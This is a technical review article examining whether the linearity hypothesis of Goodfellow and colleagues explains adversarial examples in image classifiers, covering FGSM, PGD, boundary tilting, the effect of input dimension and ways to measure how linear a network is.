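# Whether linearity explains adversarial examples in nonlinear networks and under gradient masking

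## What the linear explanation claims

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would not. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in pixel values and output a probability for each category on a fixed list. Attacks on classifiers go back at least to 2004, according to Mądry and Kolter's tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, but the term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, classified correctly, and changed the pixels by amounts that a viewer can hardly see, which led AlexNet to label the photographs "ostrich".

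This was hard to reconcile with the same networks' accuracy on new photographs. Within about a year there were two opposing explanations. One was that deep networks go wrong because they are so strongly nonlinear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that they go wrong because they are too linear. A function is linear, in the loose sense used here, when equal steps in one direction always change its output by equal amounts.

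Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued against the second explanation but described it as the generally accepted one. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, listed it among six hypotheses about why adversarial images exist and reported that researchers had not agreed on any. Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, still called the question open.

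### Budgets, gradients and attacks

Calling a change slight requires a way to measure it. Write the change as η, a list of n numbers, one for each pixel value. Its max norm, ‖η‖∞, is the largest absolute value in the list. Its 2-norm, ‖η‖₂, is its ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The two measures can give very different results. Changing one pixel by 0.1 and changing every pixel by 0.1 have the same max norm, as Tanay and Griffin point out, though a person would find the second change far larger. On an image of 784 pixels, the second change has a 2-norm 28 times that of the first.

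The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest change the attacker may make. Unless otherwise noted, ε is a max-norm limit, which means the attacker may change every pixel value at once, but none by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues chose this norm with digital cameras in mind. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range from dark to bright, so there is no good reason for a classifier to respond when every pixel changes by less than that.

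Training a network means computing its loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse, and adjusting the network's weights to lower it. Mądry and Kolter present an attack as the same procedure, except that the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. To do this, the attacker needs the input gradient, ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), where J is the loss, θ the weights, x the image and y its correct label. Each entry of the gradient corresponds to one pixel value and gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

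Suppose the loss really were linear around x. Each pixel would then add to the loss separately, in proportion to its entry in the gradient, and the most damaging change within the budget would push every pixel by the full ε, upwards where the entry is positive and downwards where it is negative. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does exactly this:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

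The fast gradient sign method requires one gradient computation. Szegedy and colleagues had used the L-BFGS optimiser to search for the change with the smallest 2-norm that would make the network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. That search was too slow to repeat throughout training.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large one. From the current point xᵗ it moves every pixel by a small amount α and then corrects:

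$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the limit. PGD recomputes the gradient at every point it reaches. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a version with a random starting point inside the budget as its standard attack; on handwritten digits it took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. *Max-loss attack and regularized attack*, a university lecture by Chan (2020), derives PGD as repeated linearisation. PGD therefore relies on the straight-line approximation only over the length of one small step, whereas FGSM relies on it over the whole budget.

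Adversarial training is training on adversarial examples made afresh against the current state of the model. Mądry and colleagues write it as a game between two optimisers, in which the inner one picks the worst change δ within the budget and the outer one picks the weights that do best against it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

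No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice researchers approximate the solution with FGSM or PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM and gave the original images and their altered copies equal weight.

### Pockets of error

Szegedy and colleagues only sketched a cause. They described adversarial examples as "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling around an image hardly ever hits. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers. A real number picked at random is practically never rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number. Tanay and Griffin turned the analogy into a classifier that puts positive irrational and negative rational numbers into the class "+", and everything else into "−". It correctly separates positive from negative numbers when they are drawn at random, but there are numbers it misclassifies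 arbitrarily close to each of them.

Szegedy and colleagues called the output of a deep network a "highly nonlinear" function of its input, but they did not say outright that nonlinearity causes the pockets. Others, including Tanay and Griffin, Machado and colleagues, and *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), attribute that claim to them. Goodfellow and colleagues set out to replace this stronger claim.

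Some evidence supported the idea that adversarial examples are rare. In experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got about half of them right. With a tailored change roughly a sixteenth as large, measured by its typical size per pixel, it got none right. Errors near an image therefore seem hard to find by accident but easy to find by search.

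But the account gave no mechanism. Tanay and Griffin ask why training should ever produce a rule as strange as the one in their example, and the 2013 paper does not explain this. The account also fit poorly with two of that paper's results.

Adversarial examples also exist for models that are not deep. Three of the MNIST classifiers had no hidden layers, so their class scores were linear functions of the pixels. Such a model separates any two classes with a single flat boundary, so it cannot have small pockets of one class inside the other. The model with the weakest regularisation (a penalty on large weights) went from 6.7% error on the training digits to 100% with an average change of 0.062 per pixel, measured as a root mean square on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is ink. Two networks with two hidden layers each needed about the same change, 0.058 and 0.065. The two linear models with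 stronger regularisation needed larger changes, up to 0.14.

The other result was transfer: adversarial examples made for one model also worked against another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. They made adversarial examples for the first network and scaled the perturbations up to a size of 0.1. The second network misclassified 43% of these examples, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. It is hard to see why networks trained on different data would share adversarial examples if those examples sat in small, scattered pockets specific to each network's irregular boundary.

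### The five claims

Goodfellow and colleagues thought they could explain adversarial examples without assuming that such examples lie in low-probability pockets of input space. Their explanation contains five separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the next.

1. **Linear behaviour in many dimensions suffices for vulnerability.** Over thousands of pixels, changes too small to notice one by one can add up to a large change in a weighted sum.
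2. **Trained deep networks are nearly linear over the length of an attack.** Goodfellow and colleagues argue this from design. Engineers choose components such as rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive signals on unchanged and block negative ones, because near-linear networks are easy to train. Even the S-shaped sigmoid units, they add, spend most of their time in the middle of the S, where it is almost straight.
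3. **So one gradient-sign step finds adversarial examples.** If the loss is close to a sloping plane across the whole budget, FGSM goes nearly to its highest point.
4. **These examples transfer because models learn similar weights.** Different networks trained for one task come to resemble the same linear classifier, and a direction that damages one will damage the others.
5. **Sufficiently nonlinear models resist.** Goodfellow and colleagues name radial basis function networks, which respond only to inputs close to a stored point.

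The first claim is mathematical, the second is empirical, and neither depends on the other. Together they imply the third. The fourth also assumes that separate training runs arrive at similar weights, which could be false even if a single network were perfectly linear.

Claim 5 does not follow from claim 1. If linear behaviour is enough to make a model vulnerable, then any model that resists attack must be nonlinear, but this does not establish how many nonlinear models resist. Linear behaviour can be sufficient for vulnerability without being necessary, because a strongly curved function can change steeply close to an image, which makes it vulnerable too. Claim 5 requires the further assumption that near-linearity is the only important cause. Goodfellow and colleagues move towards that assumption in their abstract, where they call near-linearity the "primary cause" of vulnerability, but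 in their introduction they claim only that it is "sufficient". They are more careful about capacity, writing that a network with a hidden layer can represent a function that resists attack, but that ordinary training does not favour such a function.

Conversely, a nonlinear model that is easy to fool is evidence against claim 5 but has no bearing on claims 1 to 3.

### What the first experiments showed

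The original evidence for claim 3 is the error rates of three classifiers attacked with FGSM. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a shallow softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers, misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions of their inputs, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and assigned an average probability of 96.6% to its wrong answers.

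The first of these figures illustrates only claim 1, because the softmax model's class scores are linear by construction. The maxout networks test claim 2. Mądry and colleagues later got a similar result with an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST, where FGSM at ε = 0.3 cut accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

These budgets are large. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the range from blank to full ink. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by noting that the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. On CIFAR-10, 0.1 is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the preprocessed pixel values. For ImageNet, the large photograph dataset on which invisible changes had been so surprising, they demonstrated the attack at ε = 0.007 but gave no error rate. A large budget makes it easier for the attack to succeed, and it also makes near-linearity a stronger claim, because the linear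 approximation has to hold over a greater distance.

As Goodfellow and colleagues argue, the success of an attack that takes so little computation is evidence for their interpretation. If the loss is nearly linear, one step should often work. If the loss instead varied randomly on the scale of ε, the gradient at the original image would carry little information about a point a full ε away, and one step would seldom work.

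FGSM's success is still not proof of the linear explanation, because the attack needs only the end of its step to lie on the wrong side of the boundary, however the loss behaves along the way. A network's margin is the score of the correct class minus that of the highest-scoring other class, so a negative margin means a mistake. Suppose that along the FGSM direction the margin is 1 − 0.1t − 2t², with t = 0 at the original image and t = 1 at the full budget. The tangent line at the start predicts a margin of 0.9 at the end, which would be a correct classification, but the true margin is −1.1. The attack succeeds, and almost all of the drop in margin comes from the curvature that the linear explanation leaves out.

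Supporting claim 2 directly requires examining the network's behavior along the attack path. Goodfellow and colleagues did this for a single digit and a single maxout network, and found that class scores were "conspicuously piecewise linear" as ε varied. The wrong answers also filled long unbroken stretches of the line, which is evidence against fine pockets. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports less favorable evidence. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and the line from a test image to its FGSM example crossed a large number of them, more than a line of equal length in a random direction. The paper presents this as a contradiction of the linear explanation, but the count alone does not give the slopes, and a hundred pieces with nearly the same slope still make a nearly straight line. The count does establish that FGSM can succeed on a network that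 is far from being a single linear piece over the length of the attack.

Mądry and colleagues found that for small perturbation budgets, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to produce examples close to those PGD finds. With larger budgets, they found adversarial perturbations that had a negative inner product with the gradient. A linear loss would have decreased in those directions, but the network still misclassified the perturbed inputs.

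### Vulnerable, with a useful gradient, nearly linear

Much of the later dispute comes from treating three properties as one. A network is *vulnerable* at an image if it misclassifies some point within the budget, whether or not anybody can find that point. It has a *useful gradient* if an attack that follows the gradient reaches such a point. This depends on the attack as well as the network, because a gradient that is informative only close to the image may be enough for PGD but not for FGSM. A network is *nearly linear* at an image if the tangent plane there closely approximates the loss everywhere within the budget.

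The only firm link between these properties is that a network that is both vulnerable and nearly linear has a useful gradient, even for FGSM, except in borderline cases where the small approximation error decides the outcome. The other combinations are all possible. A nearly linear network is safe if its slope is too small for any perturbation within the budget to push the image over the boundary. The curved margin in the example above still has a useful gradient. And a network that first rounds every pixel to black or white has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, although slightly changing a few grey pixels may change its answer. This is an extreme case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them.

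When FGSM fails, there may be no adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, or there may be many that the gradient at the original image does not lead to. The failure looks the same in both cases, so a different kind of attack is needed to tell them apart.

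## Whether linear behaviour is enough to make a classifier vulnerable

Claim 1 concerns classifiers that are linear by construction, so it does not depend on how deep networks behave. A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant b. The total is the score, s(x) = wᵀx + b, where x is the list of pixel values and w is the list of weights. The classifier picks a class by the sign of the score, and is more confident the further the score is from zero.

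### The dot-product argument

Adding a change η to the image moves the score by wᵀη, the sum of the products wᵢηᵢ. With a max-norm budget, no ηᵢ can exceed ε in size, so no product can exceed ε|wᵢ|. FGSM reaches this limit at every pixel at once, since the gradient of a linear score is just w, and no attack within the budget can do better. If m is the average size of a weight, the total shift is

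$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w^\top \eta \;=\; \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| \;=\; \epsilon\, m\, n$$

Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount. An attack within the budget can therefore change the classifier's answer exactly when εmn is larger than |s(x)|.

Goodfellow and colleagues stress that the shift grows with n, the number of pixels, while the limit on each pixel stays the same. They call this "accidental steganography" because the score depends only on the pattern that lines up with the weights, even when the image contains other patterns of much greater amplitude.

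The argument also explains why random noise does so little damage. If the attacker moves each pixel up or down by ε at random, the products of the weights and pixel changes mostly cancel. When all weights have about the same size, the typical shift is εm√n, which is √n times smaller than the deliberate shift, or 28 times smaller for a 784-pixel digit. Szegedy and colleagues explained this gap between random and deliberate changes with pockets of error, but a flat boundary also produces it.

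Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. Their model for distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25.

### Whether the score grows too

Tanay and Griffin object that the size of the shift matters only relative to the score it has to overcome, which is also a sum over n pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image gets larger, wᵀx and wᵀη both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays constant.

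To test this, Tanay and Griffin enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, filling in the new pixels by interpolation, and added a little random noise (up to 0.05 per pixel) at both sizes. They then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each version. A linear SVM separates two classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Tanay and Griffin measured perturbations by the 2-norm and moved each image along the weight vector itself, whereas FGSM would use only the signs of the weights. Making the SVM misclassify 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which is a root-mean-square change per pixel of 0.16 and 0.155 respectively. The classifier was therefore hardly any easier to fool with 51 times as many pixels.

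A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows when each side is right. Suppose all weights have size m, and measure each pixel from the value at which the classifier is undecided. In the first case, the pixels of a typical image lean by an average of ρ in the direction of their weights' signs. The score is then ρmn, and the ratio of shift to score is ε/ρ. In the second case, the pixels have a spread of s and point either way independently of each other. Their contributions mostly cancel, the score is only about sm√n, and the ratio is ε√n/s. With ε = 0.25 and ρ = s = 0.3, the ratios are:

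| How the score grows | Shift divided by score | n = 784 | n = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to n | ε/ρ | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| As the square root of n | ε√n/s | 23 | 167 |

A ratio above 1 means that the attack changes the classification of a typical image. In the first row, the ratio is just below 1 at both image sizes. In the second, it is well above 1 at both sizes and higher for the larger image.

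The classifier in the second row is only guessing, because its score is a sum of random terms, but a small shift in the average pixel values would make it accurate. If each pixel's average shifts by 2s/√n towards the correct side, the average score is two standard deviations from zero and the classifier is right about 97.7% of the time. With s = 0.3, that shift is 0.021 per pixel at n = 784 and 0.003 at n = 40,000. Changing every pixel by the same amount in the opposite direction cancels the evidence in an average image, and at n = 40,000 that change is less than one step of an 8-bit pixel. A linear classifier that combines many weak, independent clues can therefore be accurate and extremely fragile, and it becomes more fragile as the number of clues grows.

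Each pixel added by enlarging a digit nearly repeats its neighbours, so it provides no independent clue and the average lean does not change. The experiment therefore falls in the first row by design. It shows that pixel count alone does not make a linear classifier more vulnerable, though dimension could still matter in other cases.

### Input dimension in neural networks

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrects a different part of the original argument. Goodfellow and colleagues had treated the average weight m as fixed while n grows. In practice, engineers give each unit random starting weights whose variance is inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so that signals neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. The average weight then shrinks like 1/√n, and the shift εmn grows like √n.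 Because the unit's ordinary output stays the same size, the shift also grows like √n relative to that output, as the second row of the table shows.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend that calculation from a single unit to whole networks. As far as the linear approximation holds, a max-norm attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of the input gradient. They prove that in a freshly initialised ReLU network each entry shrinks like 1/√n, so the sum grows like √n. The result covers fully connected and convolutional networks and hardly depends on their layout. Each entry adds up contributions from every path between one pixel and the output, and the scaling of the initial weights exactly offsets the number of paths.

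The proof assumes that weights in different layers are independent and that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights. It does not cover residual networks, in which some signals skip layers. Smaller starting weights would reduce the gradient, but in a deep network they would also make the signal vanish and prevent training. The theorem concerns only the size of the gradient. Later theorems on random networks address whether an attack changes the network's answer.

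Training destroys the independence that the proof relies on, so experiments are needed to test whether the result holds for trained networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size. The summed gradient still grew like √n after training, and the networks became more vulnerable to PGD perturbations limited to 0.08% of the pixel range. Adversarial training with PGD weakened the effect and, when strong enough, removed it, but accuracy had begun to fall by then.

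This result seems to contradict the SVM experiment, since neither way of enlarging the images added any information. The results probably differ because the two models get their weights differently. A linear SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training images, so it is as smooth as they are, and enlarging the images only enlarges the weight pattern. A network starts from random weights that differ even between copies of the same pixel. In a fully connected first layer, training changes the weights on identical pixels by identical amounts, so the random differences between them persist unless a penalty shrinks them. These differences don't affect the output on an enlarged photograph, because copied pixels have equal values, but an attacker can set the copies to different values and exploit all of the differences. This reasoning is only suggestive for convolutional networks, which reuse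 the same weights across the image.

One of the measurements by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also supports this. During training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the gap increased with the square root of image size. They suggest that networks tend to return to their initial gradients away from the training points.

They therefore attribute the vulnerability to the classifier rather than the images. Other theorems on dimension assume that the data spread evenly over all input dimensions, but photographs don't, because neighbouring pixels become more strongly correlated as resolution increases. Higher resolution ought to help a classifier, and in one of their experiments it did. They built a 12-class set of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 pixels a side and compared it with shrunken copies. Ordinary training showed the same dependence on image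 size as before, but PGD training reached a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 by several methods and found that, whatever the method, the average size of a network's gradient almost determined its vulnerability. Networks trained with a simple penalty on the gradient also had nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as networks trained against PGD. This is good evidence that vulnerability to very small changes is mostly a first-order effect. The perturbation budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, a little over one step of an 8-bit pixel, so the finding may not hold for the larger budgets common in other work.

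### A linear classifier with no adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin also directly challenged the claim that linear behaviour is sufficient to make a classifier vulnerable. They constructed two classes of 100-by-100-pixel images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated the classes perfectly, including on new images. Its weights were close to zero on the left half and nearly equal across the right.

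This classifier is exactly linear and has 10,000 inputs, yet it has no adversarial examples. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half of the image mid-grey, and a person would then also place the image between the two classes. Changing the right half further, to white, produces a genuine member of the other class. In the terms of the earlier calculation, every pixel that carries weight leans by ρ = 0.5. A perturbation budget of 0.25 therefore gets the attacker halfway to the boundary, and this would still be true if the image had a million pixels.

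The example shows that linearity in many dimensions does not always produce vulnerability. It does not refute the weaker claim, which Goodfellow and colleagues derive from the dot product, that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin concede that the example is very artificial, but they object that the linear explanation does not predict which classes of images will be vulnerable.

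Tanay and Griffin raise a related objection about MNIST. The changes needed to fool a linear classifier on MNIST are plainly visible, and they argue that these changes are also easy to interpret, because the weights look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. Goodfellow and colleagues had looked at a similar pattern and judged that a person would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s. The changes that fool a deep network on ImageNet, by contrast, are invisible and look like noise. If a linear classifier can be fooled only by partly drawing the other digit, we can learn little from its failures about a deep network that is fooled by invisible changes.

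### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin propose an alternative, which starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel patterns. A class boundary must separate the classes within that part, but it also extends beyond it. If the boundary lies close alongside the data, a small step off the data towards the boundary will cross it. A small random step is unlikely to cross it, because in many dimensions a random step rarely points towards the boundary.

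The *deviation angle* is the angle between a linear classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closer average. The nearest-centroid weight vector points from one average to the other. When the deviation angle is zero, the linear classifier's boundary is perpendicular to the line between the averages. When it is near a right angle, the boundary runs almost parallel to that line and passes close to both classes.

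Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, turn the angle into a distance. With equal numbers of images in the two classes, whose averages are i and j, the mean distance from the images to the boundary is

$$d_{\text{adv}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert j - i \rVert_2 \cos\theta$$

where θ is the deviation angle and misclassified images count as negative distances. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula except through the distance between the averages. They conclude that adversarial examples arise when the boundary lies close to the data, "independently of the image space dimension".

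A tilted boundary often still classifies ordinary images correctly, because it can tilt along a direction in which images hardly vary. Extra weight on such a direction adds almost the same amount to every real image's score, and adjusting the constant b offsets it. An attacker can move an image along that direction beyond the values that real images take, so the extra weight changes its score.

Tanay and Griffin work out a case in which the data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. When they tilt the boundary along the second direction from 10% of a right angle to 90%, only 0.2% of the images change class. But the tilt brings the boundary much closer to an image one unit from the centre along the first direction, reducing the distance from 0.99 units to 0.16. If the variance in the second direction were zero, the tilt would change no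 classifications, and the boundary could come arbitrarily close to the data.

This shows that strong tilting is possible with little loss of accuracy, but not why training would produce it. Tanay and Griffin attribute it to overfitting, and they test this by varying the regularisation of an SVM on the 3s and 7s over seven settings. The deviation angle was 0.048 of a right angle with the strongest regularisation and 0.92 with the weakest. By the distance formula, the average image is at 99.7% of the greatest possible distance from the boundary in the first case and about 13% in the second.

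Error on test digits was lowest at an intermediate setting. At the three weakest settings, training error approached zero while test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting. The weights at those settings had moved into directions of low variance and looked like random noise. Some tilt therefore improves accuracy, but further tilt only fits chance patterns in the training set.

In the cleanest version of the experiment, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-noise images with pure noise, so that no rule could get every label right. An SVM that was allowed to make some training errors had a deviation angle of 0.032 of a right angle. One that had to fit every training image had a deviation angle of 0.97 of a right angle, and barely visible, noise-like changes were enough to fool it. Both classifiers were linear and had the same inputs and training images, so neither linearity nor dimension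 can explain why one was hard to fool and the other easy.

A boundary can also tilt for reasons other than overfitting, even when test error is low. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, the SVM's test error fell to 1.2%, but its deviation angle was 0.95 of a right angle. When they instead rescaled every principal component of the data to the same variance, test error was 1.5% and the angle was almost a right angle. Rescaling inflates directions in which the images hardly vary, so a penalty on large weights no longer discourages the classifier from using them. In the second case, a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to alter the classifier's answer. That classifier was also fragile against random changes.

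Tanay and Griffin also suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear equivalent of tilting, again caused by overfitting. Tilting is well supported as an explanation for linear classifiers, but the evidence for deep networks is thin. In their 2018 article, they trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with a weak and a strong penalty on its weights. The strong penalty lowered test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and fooling the network took larger changes to the image, which made more sense to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a different penalty on a maxout network and found that it either stalled training or did nothing useful. Tanay and Griffin also report that weight penalties seem to help less as models become more nonlinear.

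### Attacks that leave the true class alone

The nearest-centroid classifier is a convenient reference, but it need not be the correct rule. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) compare a linear classifier with the rule that generated the labels, which they assume is also linear. They call an attack *consistent* if it changes the classifier's answer without changing the score under the true rule. This definition makes precise Tanay and Griffin's question about whether altered MNIST digits are still clear examples of their original class.

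Let ŵ be the classifier's weights and w⋆ the true ones, with no constant term in either. Goodfellow's attack succeeds when ε‖ŵ‖₁ is at least |ŵᵀx|, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. For a max-norm budget, Vilucchio and colleagues prove that a consistent attack exists exactly when

$$\epsilon \, \min_{\nu} \lVert \hat{w} - \nu\, w_\star \rVert_1 \;\ge\; |\hat{w}^\top x|$$

The minimum is what remains of the classifier's weights after subtracting the best-fitting multiple ν of the true weights. A consistent attacker cannot exploit the part of the weights that agrees with the true rule. If ŵ is a multiple of w⋆, the left side is zero, and no consistent attack exists at any budget or in any number of dimensions. The SVM on the half-noise images is such a case because all its weight lies on the half of the image that determines the class.

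The number of dimensions matters again when the match is imperfect. Vilucchio and colleagues consider inputs whose entries are independent and normally distributed, and a classifier whose errors are spread over all its weights. They find that with a fixed budget, the probability that a consistent attack exists approaches one as the number of dimensions grows, unless the match is perfect. They scale the inputs to a total length of about 1. If the pixels have a fixed spread instead, the budget needed per pixel shrinks like 1/√n. This agrees with the second row of the table, which also assumes independent inputs. Classifiers that use only a few inputs can behave differently.

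They also drop the assumption of independence and let the variance concentrate in a few directions, as it does in photographs. When the true weights lay along the direction of greatest variance, concentrating the variance further made consistent attacks rarer. Among classifiers with the same overall agreement with the true rule, those with stray weight in low-variance directions were easier to attack than those with it in high-variance directions. Boundary tilting predicts the same ordering, which here follows from an exact formula for the probability of an attack.

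A classifier also usually cannot match the true rule exactly. For the kinds of true rule that Vilucchio and colleagues study, even the best possible estimator leaves some error when the data are finite, so some inputs always remain open to consistent attack, though more data reduce their number. The exceptions are rules that use only a few input features or take their weights from a fixed set, which a learner can sometimes recover exactly.

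The number of parameters has a less regular effect. In a version of the model whose classifier sees many features computed from a smaller set of hidden causes, adding features lowered the total error under consistent attack but raised the share of inputs that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it. Both trends reverse when the number of features becomes extreme. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest that this may explain why experiments on large networks have disagreed about whether size helps. The theory assumes normally distributed inputs and a linear true rule, which photographs do not satisfy. However, a small trained ReLU network showed the same trends on the same simulated data.

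### What has to be added to linearity

A linear classifier has adversarial examples when two further conditions hold. First, the total size of its weights must be large compared with the score of a typical image, so that a small change to every pixel can reverse the classification. Second, much of that weight must lie on patterns that have little to do with the true class, or else the attack will change what the image shows. If only the first condition holds, the task is one in which a small change to the image changes the correct answer.

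Both conditions are easier to meet when the input has many dimensions. A classifier can then combine weak evidence from thousands of pixels, and there are many directions in which real images hardly vary, so training barely constrains the weights along them. But high dimensionality doesn't guarantee either condition, as the half-noise images show. How far a classifier meets them depends on its regularisation, the scaling of its inputs and its starting weights.

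## How linear trained networks are over the length of an attack

Claim 2, that trained deep networks are nearly linear over the length of an attack, depends on how long the attack is. Almost any network is nearly linear over a short enough step, so the claim means little without a stated perturbation budget.

Attacks on MNIST usually can change each of the 784 pixels by up to 0.25, and changing all of them by that much gives a 2-norm of 7. In the slides for a guest lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2016) showed a change with a 2-norm of 3.96 that gives an image a different true class, and remarked that attacks typically use 7. A network that is nearly linear over an attack of that length is therefore nearly linear over a greater distance than the one separating some images from another class.

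### Four measures of linearity

There are at least four ways to measure how linear a network is near an image, and they can give conflicting results for the same network. All four can use the margin, m(x).

The strictest measure of linearity is whether the whole attack stays inside one *linear region*, a set of inputs over which no ReLU unit switches on or off. Within a region, a ReLU network computes one affine function, so each class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. If the original and altered images lie in the same region, the class scores change at a constant rate along the straight line between them.

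The *tangent error* is the largest mistake that the tangent plane at x makes anywhere within the budget:

$$E(\epsilon) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big|\, m(x+\delta) - m(x) - \delta^\top \nabla m(x) \,\big|$$

This comes closest to claim 2. No one can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers search for a bad point and may miss the worst one.

The *gradient cosine* is the cosine of the angle between the gradients at two nearby points. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It does not depend on their lengths, and neither does FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient's components.

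*Curvature* is the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves, and the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, contains it for every direction. For a step η,

$$m(x+\eta) \approx m(x) + \eta^\top \nabla m(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^\top H \eta$$

Suppose η is an FGSM step that lowers the margin, so that η = −ε s, where s is the sign of the margin's gradient. The linear term then has size ε‖∇m(x)‖₁ and the curved term has size ½ε²|sᵀHs|, so the linear term is larger when ε is below 2‖∇m(x)‖₁/|sᵀHs|. In the earlier example of a margin that falls as 1 − 0.1t − 2t², the two terms are equal at a twentieth of the full budget, where each has lowered the margin by only 0.005. In this example, the linear term is therefore larger only over distances too short for an attack to succeed.

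Curvature is not a reliable measure of how linear a ReLU network's class scores are over the length of an attack. The scores are linear within each region and change slope only at the boundaries between regions, so the Hessian is zero wherever it exists. A ReLU network can therefore have zero curvature at every test image and still have a large tangent error around each one. Counting linear regions can overstate nonlinearity, because the count can be high where the slopes hardly differ.

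How linear a network appears also depends on whether one measures the margin or the loss. With two classes, the usual training loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is curved even when the margin m is exactly linear. If an attack on a linear classifier lowers the margin steadily from 5 to −5, the loss rises from 0.007 to 5.007, but its tangent at the start predicts only 0.074. The gradient of the loss never changes direction, but it is about 75 times longer at the class boundary than at the original image. The tangent error of the loss therefore makes this classifier look very nonlinear, even though FGSM is the best possible attack on it. The margin or the class scores are a fairer test of claim 2, because they leave out the curvature that the loss function adds.

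### The first plots

Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a maxout network's scores for all ten classes as they moved an image of a digit 4 along the FGSM direction, varying ε from negative to positive values. The network classifies the image correctly only in a narrow range around the original. Further out, its predictions become very extreme, and the inputs no longer look like digits.

A maxout network always produces piecewise-linear curves, so their having few visible bends is more informative than their being piecewise linear. Even the scarcity of bends is partly guaranteed, because a piecewise-linear network has a finite number of linear regions, and any straight line that runs far enough ends up in one region and stays there. Long straight stretches at the edges of such a plot are therefore unavoidable, and only the part within the budget bears on claim 2.

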